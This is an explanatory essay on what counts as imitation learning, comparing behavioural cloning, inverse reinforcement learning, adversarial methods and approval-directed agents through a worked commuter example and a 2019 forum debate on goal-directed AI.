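# What counts as imitation learning, and whether inverse reinforcement learning and approval-directed agents belong to it

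## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of a demonstrator, such as a driver, a surgeon guiding a robot arm, or a person typing replies to questions. Researchers use it when a task is easier to show than to describe. For example, hardly anyone could write a formula that scores good driving, but millions of people can drive while a computer records the road and the steering wheel.

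Writers disagree about which methods count as imitation learning. The simplest method, behavioural cloning (BC), trains a system to predict what the demonstrator would do and then do what it predicts. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what the demonstrator seems to want. Many researchers count it as the second main kind of imitation learning, while others use the term only for methods that predict the demonstrator's actions. Approval-directed agents, a design from AI safety research, are harder to classify. Such an agent takes whichever action it expects a human would rate highest after thinking it over, even if no human has ever taken that action.

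### A question in a comment thread

The harder case came up on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI safety. By early January 2019, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had published a post there called "Will humans build goal-directed agents?", which gave imitation learning as an example of how to build an agent that is not goal-directed. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and forum regular, doubted the example. Dai argued that if the demonstrator has goals, an imitator that copes with unfamiliar situations presumably has to do the same sort of goal-directed reasoning as the demonstrator.

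Dai then turned to approval-directed agents, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed as another way to avoid goal-directedness. When Dai reread the proposal, he thought it looked a lot like imitation learning applied to a human with extra time to think. He asked Shah whether approval-directed agents count as a form of imitation learning and, if not, whether any difference between the two matters for safety.

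Shah answered that the two were very similar but not exactly the same, and he could not name a safety-relevant difference offhand. Later in the thread, Dai looked into what the term "imitation learning" covers, found IRL classified under it, and concluded that a category this broad could probably include approval-directed agents too. That inference needs checking, because it holds only if the reason for classifying IRL as imitation learning also applies to approval-directed agents.

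To follow the thread, a reader needs to know Shah's idea of a goal-directed agent. In an earlier post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he compares two players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches through the possible continuations for its best move. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically, but if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player is still perfect while the player with the table loses to almost anyone. Roughly, Shah counts an agent as goal-directed if an observer can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. He admits that he doesn't know how to say which goals count, though "human well-being" should and "follow this exact table of moves" should not.

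The next post in the series, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019), makes clearer what he hoped to gain from the distinction. Shah complains that writing on AI risk assumed a superintelligent system would maximise a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) over the long run. If designers get that function slightly wrong, a capable enough system may do something terrible in pursuit of it. Shah wanted people to look for designs that contain no such function. He had worked on a particularly hard form of IRL, inferring people's values from demonstrators with unknown biases, and had grown pessimistic about it.

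The definition matters because a claim about "imitation learners" applies only to the systems the term includes. If imitation learning means BC, there is a fair case for Shah's example, because the clone resembles the player with the table. If the term includes IRL, it also covers systems that infer a reward function and then search for whatever scores highest on it, which is close to the design he was trying to avoid. Dai noticed this and asked which form Shah meant. Shah leaned towards "most of them" but said he was unsure, and in a comment under the later post he moved imitation learning into an unclear middle group, alongside systems that pursue a goal they take from somebody else. There was a similar problem with approval-directed agents. A reader of *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* asked in what sense doing what another agent likes is not a goal, and the reply dropped the phrase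 "not goal-directed" but kept the distinction. More formal work needs the same caution. For example, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make a safety argument for one kind of imitator, and calling a new design an imitator is not enough to extend the argument to it.

### The terms, and a commuter

A woman can drive to work by route A, which takes 20 minutes, or route B, which takes 30. Over ten working days, a device in her car records that she takes A eight times and B twice. Nobody asks her why. She may have taken B because it goes past a good bakery, or because she was distracted and missed the turning.

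A *state*, written s, is the situation in which an agent has to choose. The commuter has only one state, at home in the morning with two roads open. An *action*, written a, is what the agent does, which for the commuter is taking road A or road B. Most real tasks have many states, and each action helps determine the next one.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s, usually written π(a | s). A *demonstration* is a record of the demonstrator acting, typically a sequence of states and actions, so the device in the car has collected ten state-action pairs, not the commuter's policy. Someone who habitually takes A 80% of the time will take it on exactly eight days in about 30% of ten-day stretches, compared with about 23% for someone who takes it 70% of the time. Ten mornings are therefore too few to distinguish these two people with any confidence.

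A *reward function*, R(s, a), gives a score to an action in a state. One candidate for the commuter charges a point for every minute on the road, so that A scores −20 and B scores −30. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) takes a reward function as given and searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The subscripts count time steps, E stands for the average over the possible random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner typically tries actions and shifts towards the ones that score well. No demonstrator is involved, but an engineer usually writes the reward function.

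*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it acts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, posed it in 1998. The standard version starts with demonstrations and a description of how the world responds to each action. The task is to find a reward function that would explain the behaviour, meaning one on which the demonstrator does well, or at least better than chance. More than one reward function always fits, so each method needs a further rule for choosing among them. For example, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's.

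Strictly speaking, IRL ends once it has inferred a reward function. To get behaviour, a designer then has to run RL or some other planning method on that function. People who call IRL a form of imitation learning generally have both steps in mind. Someone who thinks only of the first step will find the classification odd, since inferring a person's motives is not yet imitating them.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy says how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

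ρ(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

Here P is the probability that the pair comes up at that step when the agent follows the policy. This is easy to work out for the commuter because she starts every morning in the same state. With γ = 0.9, the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, so if she takes A 80% of the time, her occupancy measure is 8 for A and 2 for B. The expected total reward is the sum of each entry multiplied by its reward. On the minutes-only scoring, that is 8 × (−20) + 2 × (−30) = −220.

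In longer tasks, the policy and the occupancy measure contain different information. A policy specifies what a driver would do in each state, including states that never arise. The occupancy measure describes how often she is in each state and what she does there. A careful driver may have an excellent policy for when two wheels are on the verge, but that state has an occupancy close to zero because she hardly ever gets there. Occupancy measures make it possible to compare two drivers over whole journeys instead of one decision at a time.

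Last comes the *approval-directed agent*. The post *Abstract approval-direction* defines it as an agent that picks the action a with the highest V(a), where V(a) is the extent to which a human operator would consider a to be a good action on reflection. In symbols:

choose the a that maximises V(a)

V and a reward function both attach numbers to actions, but an RL agent chooses actions to maximise a total that builds up over time, while V rates only the single action in front of the agent. The operator can take the distant future into account when rating that action, so the agent adds up nothing itself. The post contrasts this design with a goal-directed one, in which engineers formulate a utility function and build an agent to maximise it. It also concedes that a formal definition of V would need formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection", neither of which looks easy. In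 practice the agent has to work from a prediction of V, because no operator will reflect at length on every option.

That definition doesn't include demonstrations. The operator need not have taken any of the actions on the list, or even thought of them. The agent only needs to predict her opinion of them well.

### What behavioural cloning makes of the record

BC treats demonstrations the way a spam filter treats labelled emails. The state is the input, the action is the correct answer, and training adjusts the policy until the recorded answers are as probable as possible. For the commuter the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let p be the probability that the policy gives to A, which leaves 1 − p for B. The probability of her ten mornings, in the order in which they happened, is then

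p⁸ × (1 − p)²

The logarithm of this is 8 ln p + 2 ln(1 − p). Its slope, 8/p − 2/(1 − p), is zero at the maximum, p = 0.8. So the clone takes A with probability 80% and B with probability 20%. An even split would make her record about one seventh as probable. Always taking A would make it impossible, since she took B twice.

BC does not use the travel times. If B were the 20-minute road and A the 30-minute one, the same ten records would produce the same clone. BC also does not determine whether the B days were errands or mistakes. The clone takes B at the rate it appears in the records, though not on the same days. A designer can set the clone to output only its most probable action, and then it will drive A every morning, but that rule is the designer's addition to what the clone has learned.

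Now the city opens a bridge, which creates a 10-minute route C that the commuter has never driven. The state is also new, because three roads are open and every recorded morning had two. The training objective contains no term for this state, so policies that give C a probability of 0%, 50% or 100% there all fit the record equally well.

The clone will still output probabilities. If it doesn't detect the bridge, it keeps giving 80% and 20%. If the designers had included a slot for C from the start, training would have pushed its probability towards zero, because the commuter took C on none of the ten mornings. That zero is easy to misread as a preference, but she never turned C down, since there was no bridge to cross. If the designers add the slot afterwards, what the clone does with it depends on how they built the clone and not on anything the commuter did. The player with the table at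 least had an entry for every position when the rules changed, even if the entries were now wrong, whereas the clone has learned nothing about route C.

The other methods will have to deal with the same commuter and the same bridge.

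## How do researchers define imitation learning?

Every common definition of imitation learning covers BC. Writers disagree about what else it covers, and much of the disagreement depends on which feature of BC they think matters most. The commuter's clone learned from a record of her driving, which is the feature the demonstration-based definition uses. The matching definition is about the result, which was that the clone split its mornings between the two roads in the same proportions as she does. The prediction definition is about how the designers trained the clone, which was to predict her choice.

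### Learning from demonstrations

The demonstration-based definition is the broadest. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey for roboticists and machine learning researchers, defines imitation learning as the "process of learning from demonstrations, and the study of algorithms to do so". This definition doesn't specify what the learner should take from the demonstrations. The survey then divides the field into BC, which replicates the behaviour directly, and IRL, which is "learning the hidden objectives of the desired behavior from demonstrations".

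Osa and colleagues treat the choice between BC and IRL as a search for the most compact description of a behaviour. Tying a knot is hard to describe with a reward function, so BC, which maps the layout of the task directly to a movement, may work better. IRL is better suited to a four-legged robot crossing rough ground, because a reward function that scores features of the terrain can carry over to terrain the robot has never crossed. On this view, it makes sense to group the two methods together, because an engineer with demonstrations has to choose between them.

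*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, still makes this division, calling BC and IRL "the two primary approaches to imitation learning". Both start from the same dataset. BC learns a mapping from states to actions, while IRL infers a reward function and then runs RL on it. The textbook treats inferring the reward and running RL as a single imitation method.

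Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning*, also report that the field is conventionally divided into BC and IRL, but they add a class for adversarial methods. In these, a second network learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the policy learns to behave in ways that the network can't tell apart from the demonstrations. The best-known example, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), shows why they wanted the extra class. Researchers who agree that GAIL is imitation learning evidently find it harder to agree on which kind. Osa and colleagues discuss it in their chapter on IRL, yet their table of methods lists the GAIL paper under BC.

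Some machine learning researchers define imitation learning more narrowly, excluding IRL. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) cites a paper called "Bridging the gap between imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning", whose title implies that IRL is not a kind of imitation learning. One title isn't much evidence, but the paper appeared in an IEEE journal on neural networks, so the narrower usage is not confined to AI safety forums.

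### Where the terms came from

BC and IRL have separate histories. Osa and colleagues trace IRL back to "inverse optimal control", a problem in control theory, and cite a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman. Russell's 1998 formulation brought the idea into machine learning. BC grew out of attempts to get machines to copy people. In 1988, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle from images of the road. According to Osa and colleagues, it drove across North America. The name "behavioural cloning" came later. Osa and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Michael Bain and Claude Sammut for it, while Zheng and colleagues date the first formal definition to 1999.

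Roboticists had their own term, "learning from demonstration", which became popular after Stefan Schaal and Christopher Atkeson used it in 1997. In a 1999 article, Schaal asked whether imitation learning was the route to humanoid robots. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published "Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning", which considered a learner that has no reward function but can watch an expert perform the task. Inferring the reward was now a step towards performing the task, hence the "via" in the title. Brenna Argall and colleagues kept the roboticists' term for their 2009 survey of the field, which dealt at length with how to collect demonstrations and with the differences between a human body and a robot's.

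*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) treats "imitation learning", "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as names for the same general framework. It also says that "imitation learning" first meant something narrower, a set of techniques for mimicking how humans do specific tasks. Treating the three terms as synonyms may partly explain why the meaning widened. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from the start, so anyone who accepts "apprenticeship learning" as a synonym also accepts IRL as imitation learning, even if they never considered whether inferring someone's motive is a way of imitating them.

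### Matching the demonstrator

Osa and colleagues have a second, more demanding account in the same book. When they formulate the problem mathematically, they say that the goal is a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, and they write it as

π* = arg min D(q(φ), p(φ))

φ stands for the features of behaviour the designer chooses to measure. The demonstrator's policy produces a distribution of those features, q, and the learner's policy produces another, p. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and "arg min" means the policy that makes D smallest.

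Osa and colleagues call this "a common optimization-based strategy", which doesn't imply that all imitation learning takes this form. But many writers describe the goal in similar terms. For example, *Graph-Based Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Benders Decomposition* (2025), which applies learning to a technique for solving large optimisation problems, describes the objective as learning a policy that approximates the expert's behaviour.

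Under the matching definition, how closely the learner must copy the commuter depends on φ. If the designer measures which road she takes, the learner has to take A on 80% of mornings and B on 20%. If the designer measures only whether she reaches the office, every policy that gets to work is a perfect match, including one that takes B every day.

Matching an average is a weaker requirement than matching a whole distribution, which is what the formula above compares. The commuter's average journey is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 minutes. Once the bridge opens, a learner could match that average without ever using the road she normally takes, by taking the 10-minute route C on 40% of mornings and B on the other 60% (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22). A learner that had to match the full distribution of her journey times could not use the bridge at all, because none of her recorded journeys took 10 minutes.

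The choice of D matters too. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln( q(a) / p(a) )

where the sum runs over the actions (or over whatever else the designer measures). Swapping q and p changes the answer. Imagine that the designer wants a clone that does the same thing every morning. With the demonstrator's distribution first, as written here, "always A" comes out infinitely far from the commuter, because she took B twice and this clone gives B no probability. With the learner's distribution first, "always A" scores ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, and "always B" scores about 1.61, so "always A" is a respectable second best to copying her proportions. BC's usual training objective, making the recorded actions as probable as possible, corresponds to putting the demonstrator first.

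The matching definition does not restrict how the learner comes to resemble the demonstrator. It can include a system that infers a reward function along the way, and some forms of IRL are methods for minimising the distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's. An approval-directed agent fits the definition less well, because its rule for choosing actions has no term for how close its behaviour is to anyone else's.

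### Predicting the next action

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) use the term much more narrowly. They begin with supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict the right label for each input. When the program's outputs affect its next inputs, people usually call those outputs actions. They write that supervised learning "in that regime is commonly called 'imitation learning'", with the demonstrator's actions as the labels.

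Cohen and colleagues describe "pure imitation learning" as "trying to pick the same actions as a demonstrator would". They consider work on inferring a demonstrator's goals and then pursuing them only adjacent to it, along with work on matching some outcomes of the demonstrator's policy, such as the average values of chosen features. Their description therefore excludes IRL and the learner that matched the commuter's 22 minutes by taking the bridge.

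The prediction definition also has a standard formula, which *Graph-Based Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Benders Decomposition* gives for BC:

π̂ = arg min over π of Σ L(π(s), π*(s))

The sum runs over every state in every demonstration. π*(s) is the action that the demonstrator took in state s, π(s) is the learner's prediction, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. If L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the recorded action, this is the calculation that produced the commuter's 80% clone. The formula doesn't account for the states that the learner will reach once it starts acting, whereas the matching formula can include them through p.

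Prediction also requires less knowledge than IRL does. Cohen and colleagues point out that an imitation learner doesn't have to learn how its environment works. A program can predict which road the commuter will take from her record alone, but the standard version of IRL also needs a map, because it has to work out which choices would have served her best.

Someone who defines imitation as prediction may still care about matching. Cohen and colleagues say that anyone who runs an imitator probably wants events to unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge. They prove that, with high probability, their imitator's policy converges to the demonstrator's, provided that the demonstrator's policy is one of the countably many candidates the imitator considers, so their imitator would also meet the matching definition. The two definitions differ only on systems that come to resemble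 the demonstrator by some means other than prediction, such as inferring her goals.

There is an objection to the prediction definition in the way textbooks introduce BC. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents BC as one natural approach, which reduces the imitation learning problem to a standard supervised learning task. If imitation learning simply were supervised learning, there would be nothing to reduce. On the textbook's usage, the problem is to learn from an expert how to act, and prediction is one solution. I think that is too quick as a refutation, since 

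Cohen and colleagues report how people use the term "imitation learning", and people use it both narrowly and broadly. But the narrow usage is not the default in teaching.

### A definition from 2025

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis formally define imitation learning in their November 2025 survey. Under their Definition 1.1, an agent seeks to acquire a policy "by observing and imitating the behavior of" one or more proficient agents, called the expert. The agent must use a dataset provided by the expert to approximate the expert's policy. Because the definition itself uses the word "imitating," its meaning depends mostly on this requirement to approximate the policy.

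The definition allows the dataset to contain states with actions, states alone, or "other supervisory signals", but the learner must aim for action probabilities close to the expert's in each state. Behavioral cloning (BC) clearly meets this definition.

IRL is harder to fit in, though Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make it one of their three main categories. The other two are explicit imitation, where the learner sees both states and actions, and implicit imitation, where it sees only states. They say that most imitation learning addresses "how" an expert solves a task, while IRL addresses "why" the expert behaves that way. In the commuter's case, the "how" is that she takes A four days out of five, and the "why" might be that she dislikes traffic but likes a certain bakery.

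Inferring why someone acts as they do need not reproduce their behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis themselves say that IRL infers the objective "rather than directly learning and replicating the expert policy", and that RL on the inferred reward can then achieve "similar (or even superior) performance". Suppose an IRL system concludes that the commuter cares only about minutes. RL will then take A every morning, averaging 20 minutes to her 22 but differing from her on two mornings in ten. Whether it has approximated her policy depends on how much difference "approximate" allows, which the definition doesn't specify. If she took B for the bakery, the system has inferred the wrong objective, and its faster commute is a result of that error.

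Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis acknowledge that the definition can "quickly become vague and ambiguous" in more specific practical settings. An expert might provide anything from complete first-person records to shaky video or spoken instructions. Some tasks require an exact copy of the expert's movements, while others require only a similar result. Designers may also want the learner to be safer, more efficient or simply better than the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that imitation learners are not generally meant to outperform the expert, but they include several methods that aim to do so.

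Their categories also mix two criteria. They distinguish explicit from implicit imitation by the data, but set IRL apart from both by what the learner infers. Of the five IRL papers they review in detail, three use full demonstrations, one uses video and one uses observed states, so classifying by data alone would have put them in different categories. They place GAIL under explicit imitation.

One way to clarify the definition is to apply its requirement to approximate the expert's policy strictly. IRL would then count only when it aims to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, not when it aims to do better, which would exclude some methods that the survey includes. Another is to drop the requirement and include any method that learns from demonstrations. All the survey's methods would then count, but the definition would be of little use for predicting how the resulting system will behave.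 Bagnell's 2015 report *An Invitation to Imitation* combines the two ideas, describing algorithms that "attempt to improve performance by mimicking a teacher's decisions and behaviors". That works well as long as mimicking the teacher improves performance.

### Narrow value learning

Shah grouped the methods differently in *What is narrow value learning?*, a post online by mid-January 2019, which contrasts ambitious and narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning aims to work out what humans value well enough to judge situations that nobody has met before. Narrow value learning aims only to produce behaviour that people want in some limited domain, and that behaviour need not carry over to new circumstances.

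Shah calls imitation learning the simplest form of narrow value learning and says it limits a system to its supervisor's level of performance. Learning from preferences over behaviour can exceed that level, because a supervisor can often judge a performance that she couldn't give herself. Shah also classes most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as narrow. He says researchers often present IRL as a technique for imitation, and that the early algorithms tried to match features of the demonstrations rather than exceed them. In his view, the reason to prefer IRL to behavioural cloning is that it may need fewer examples and generalise a little better. A commenter objected that the two methods can also lead to different actions when the learner has limited capacity.

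The term "imitation learning" therefore has two meanings in one short post. It first means the simple copying that Shah contrasts with learning from preferences, and later a broader project that uses IRL as a technique. This doesn't damage his argument, because his own category depends on what a system does, not on whether it explicitly represents anyone's values.

In another exchange under the post, a commenter noted that Christiano had used "narrow value learning" to mean learning a person's instrumental goals and values, the things she wants as a means to something else. The commenter suggested that BC and approval-directed agents are both narrow value learning on Shah's definition but not on Christiano's. Shah agreed about his own definition but was unsure about Christiano's. He would have included both methods there too, because a sufficiently good clone or approval-directed agent would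 need to learn such goals to work well in its domain. He had reused the term on purpose because he thought the two definitions described the same thing.

In the reply, Shah classifies systems by what they would have to learn to succeed. By that standard, BC and IRL also become harder to distinguish, because a clone that predicted the commuter's choices well enough, including those involving the bridge, would presumably have learned something about her reasons. But the reply doesn't settle Dai's question, because BC and approval-directed agents can both belong to narrow value learning without either being a kind of the other.

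The table applies each definition to the three methods, treating IRL and the RL that follows it as one method. It also includes narrow value learning, a wider class than imitation learning, for comparison.

| Definition | BC | IRL followed by RL | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-based | Yes | Yes | Only if it learns to predict approval from demonstrations |
| Matching | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour | No; it maximises approval, not resemblance |
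| Prediction | Yes | No | No; it predicts ratings, not a demonstrator's actions |
| Definition 1.1 (2025) | Yes | Included in the survey, but a poor fit when the system outperforms the demonstrator | No; it does not try to approximate an expert's policy |
| Narrow value learning | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

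## Do behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning aim at the same behaviour?

IRL fits the matching definition only if it aims to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, and inferring a reward doesn't obviously have that aim. The best argument that it does comes from three papers published between 2004 and 2016. The last proves that one standard form of IRL, followed by a suitable form of RL, recovers the demonstrator's policy, which is also BC's target. When the proof's conditions fail, though, the two methods can produce very different behaviour.

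### Matching features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. The reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the vector of features and the weights w are unknown.

Under that assumption, a policy's expected total reward depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates:

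μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the policy's feature expectations, and the expected total reward is w · μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then for every weight vector of length at most 1,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(π_E)| ≤ ε

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The learner does nearly as well as the demonstrator on her true reward without anyone finding out what that reward is.

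Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, runs RL on the resulting reward, and adds the new policy to the list. It stops when the widest possible margin is at most ε. A random mixture of the policies on the list then comes within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover the true reward. The post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward function" in the loop as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from the policies found so far. On that description, RL looks for a policy that the classifier will misclassify as the demonstrator's, so the reward is a tool for copying.

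But an equal score doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. If travel time is the only feature, the learner that matched the commuter's 22-minute average by using the bridge gets the same score as she does, even though it never takes her usual road.

### Choosing among the matches

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to this looseness. Many policies have the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng had no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths that matches the features and is otherwise as spread out as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. When each action has a certain outcome, the probability of a path ζ is then

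P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z

Here f_ζ contains the path's total for each feature, θ contains the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. The algorithm chooses the θ that makes the recorded paths most probable. The gradient of the log-probability is the difference between the demonstrated feature totals and the expected totals under the model, so the two are equal at the maximum.

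Take the commuter with her original two roads, and let her reward be −θ for each minute of travel. B takes 10 minutes longer than A, so the model puts the odds of A against B at exp(10θ). She took A eight times and B twice, which is odds of 4 to 1. Therefore

10θ = ln 4, and θ = 0.139 per minute

With this value of θ, A's 20 minutes give exp(−20θ) = 1/16 and B's 30 minutes give exp(−30θ) = 1/64, so A's share of the total is 4/5. The soft policy chooses each road in proportion to these numbers, so it takes A on 80% of mornings and B on 20%, the same split as the clone.

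Unlike BC, IRL used the travel times to arrive at the 80/20 policy. If B were the 20-minute road instead, IRL would estimate a negative θ, implying that she prefers longer drives, but the policy would still be 80/20. θ measures how reliably she takes the shorter road, whatever her reason.

BC and IRL no longer agree if a third road, D, was also open on all ten mornings. D takes 25 minutes, and she never used it. If the reward depends only on minutes, the fitted IRL model must still give D some probability. The fitted probabilities are 68% for A, 24% for D and 8% for B, and the average is still 22 minutes. BC, with D added as an option, would give it a probability of zero. IRL can match that only if the designer lets the reward penalise D for something other than its travel time.

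Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as road type and number of turns. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, a modest gain over the 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. They describe the goal of imitation learning as learning to predict an agent's behaviour and decisions, and they judged IRL by how well it did so. The prediction definition excludes IRL because of how it is trained, even though some of IRL's inventors wanted it for prediction.

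### From a reward to an occupancy measure

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why IRL algorithms infer a reward at all, since researchers often judge them by how well the final policy imitates the demonstrator. To find out what inferring a reward achieves, they worked out which policy the process produces.

They use a cost c(s, a), which is a reward with its sign reversed. Write ρ for the learner's occupancy measure and ρ_E for the demonstrator's. For a given cost, the RL step chooses the policy that minimises

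Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, added up over time with the usual discounting. It rewards the learner for keeping its options open, and it is why the commuter's soft policy sometimes takes B. The IRL step looks for a cost that is low for the demonstrator and high for everyone else:

max over c of [ min over π of ( Σ ρc − H(π) ) − Σ ρ_E c − ψ(c) ]

ψ is the *regulariser*, a penalty that the designer puts on cost functions she wants to discourage. The proof then takes four steps.

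1. Replace policies with occupancy measures. Given ρ, anyone can recover the policy in the states it visits by dividing, π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′. The commuter's 8 and 2 become 80% and 20%.

2. Collect everything into one expression, L(ρ, c) = Σ (ρ − ρ_E) c − H − ψ(c). IRL maximises it over c after minimising it over ρ. RL then finds the ρ that goes with the chosen c.

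3. Swap the order. L curves upwards in ρ and never curves upwards in c, so minimising first and maximising first lead to the same saddle point. IRL finds the cost at that point and RL finds the policy. Ho and Ermon can therefore look for the policy directly, by asking which ρ does best against the worst cost anyone could choose for it.

4. Work out the worst cost. Suppose that ψ is constant, so that no cost function is discouraged. A learner that always takes A has occupancies of 10 and 0, where the commuter has 8 and 2. Charge it k for A and −k for B, and the sum in L grows by 2k + 2k = 4k. Since k has no upper limit, neither does the sum. The only way to avoid this is to have ρ = ρ_E everywhere, which by the first step means having the commuter's policy.

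For other regularisers, the last step produces a finite penalty in place of an infinite one. Mathematicians call the result the convex conjugate of ψ and write it ψ*. The policy that comes out of IRL followed by RL is

π = arg min [ ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) − H(π) ]

This is close to the matching formula of Osa and colleagues, with visits to state-action pairs as the features and ψ* as the measure of distance. Ho and Ermon conclude that IRL can be seen as "a procedure that tries to induce a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure". Their result is a very strong formal case for calling IRL imitation, but it covers inferring the reward and running RL on it together, and the RL step has to include the entropy term. Ordinary RL on the commuter's inferred reward would produce a policy that takes A every morning.

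### What the regulariser does

The choice of ψ determines what the learner has to copy. With a constant ψ, the learner has to match the demonstrations exactly. This is useless in a large environment, because a few recorded journeys leave most state-action pairs with a count of zero, so the learner could never go anywhere the demonstrator happened not to go in the recordings.

A designer can instead allow only cost functions that are weighted sums of chosen features, and set ψ to infinity for all others. This gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with an added entropy term. It works in large environments, but Ho and Ermon warn that it may fail to imitate the demonstrator if no allowed cost function explains the demonstrator's behaviour well. Road D was a small example of this problem.

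GAIL uses a third regulariser, which permits any cost below zero and imposes a larger penalty as the cost of the demonstrator's own actions rises. The resulting ψ* is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences of the two occupancy measures from their average. GAIL estimates this divergence with its second network. Training alternates between updating that network and taking an RL step that moves the policy towards state-action pairs the network attributes to the demonstrator. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), on imitation among several agents, still describes GAIL as minimising the divergence between occupancy measures with a bonus for entropy.

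The case for calling IRL imitation has a drawback here, because the closer a method gets to pure matching, the less reason there is to call it inverse reinforcement learning. Osa and colleagues say in a footnote that GAIL can't be fully classified as IRL because it doesn't recover the reward function. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, GAIL's network can do no better than give every state-action pair even odds of coming from either one, and a score that is the same for every pair can't be used to infer what the demonstrator wanted.

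### Several methods, several distances

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, and Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, then independently asked whether other methods could be written in the same form. They reached largely the same answer, that each method minimises some divergence between the learner and the demonstrator.

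It is less obvious that BC belongs here, since it seems to compare single actions and ignore where they lead. To see why it does, write out the probability of a whole trajectory τ under a policy. It is the probability of the first state, multiplied at each step by π(a | s) and by the probability that the world responds as it did. The demonstrator and the learner act in the same world, so when one probability is divided by the other, everything except the policies cancels:

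ln [ P_E(τ) / P_π(τ) ] = Σ ln [ π_E(a | s) / π(a | s) ]

Averaged over the demonstrator's trajectories, the left side is the KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions, with the demonstrator's first. On the right, only ln π(a | s) depends on the learner, and BC maximises this term on the recorded actions. So BC also matches whole trajectories, and it can do so without knowing the environment's dynamics.

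The comparison also includes DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) and adversarial IRL (AIRL). DAgger lets the learner act and asks the demonstrator what she would have done in the states the learner reached. AIRL resembles GAIL but also aims to recover a usable reward.

| Method | What the learner minimises | States that count | Needed besides demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | KL divergence between action probabilities, demonstrator first | The demonstrator's | Nothing |
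| DAgger | The same, according to Ghasemipour and colleagues; a bound on total variation, according to Ke and colleagues | Those that the learner reaches during training | A demonstrator who answers questions |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures, with an entropy bonus | Both | Practice in the environment |
| AIRL | KL divergence between occupancy measures, learner first | Mainly the learner's | Practice in the environment |

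*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The two groups describe DAgger differently because Ke and colleagues bound the distance between whole trajectories, while Ghasemipour and colleagues write down the loss at each round of training.

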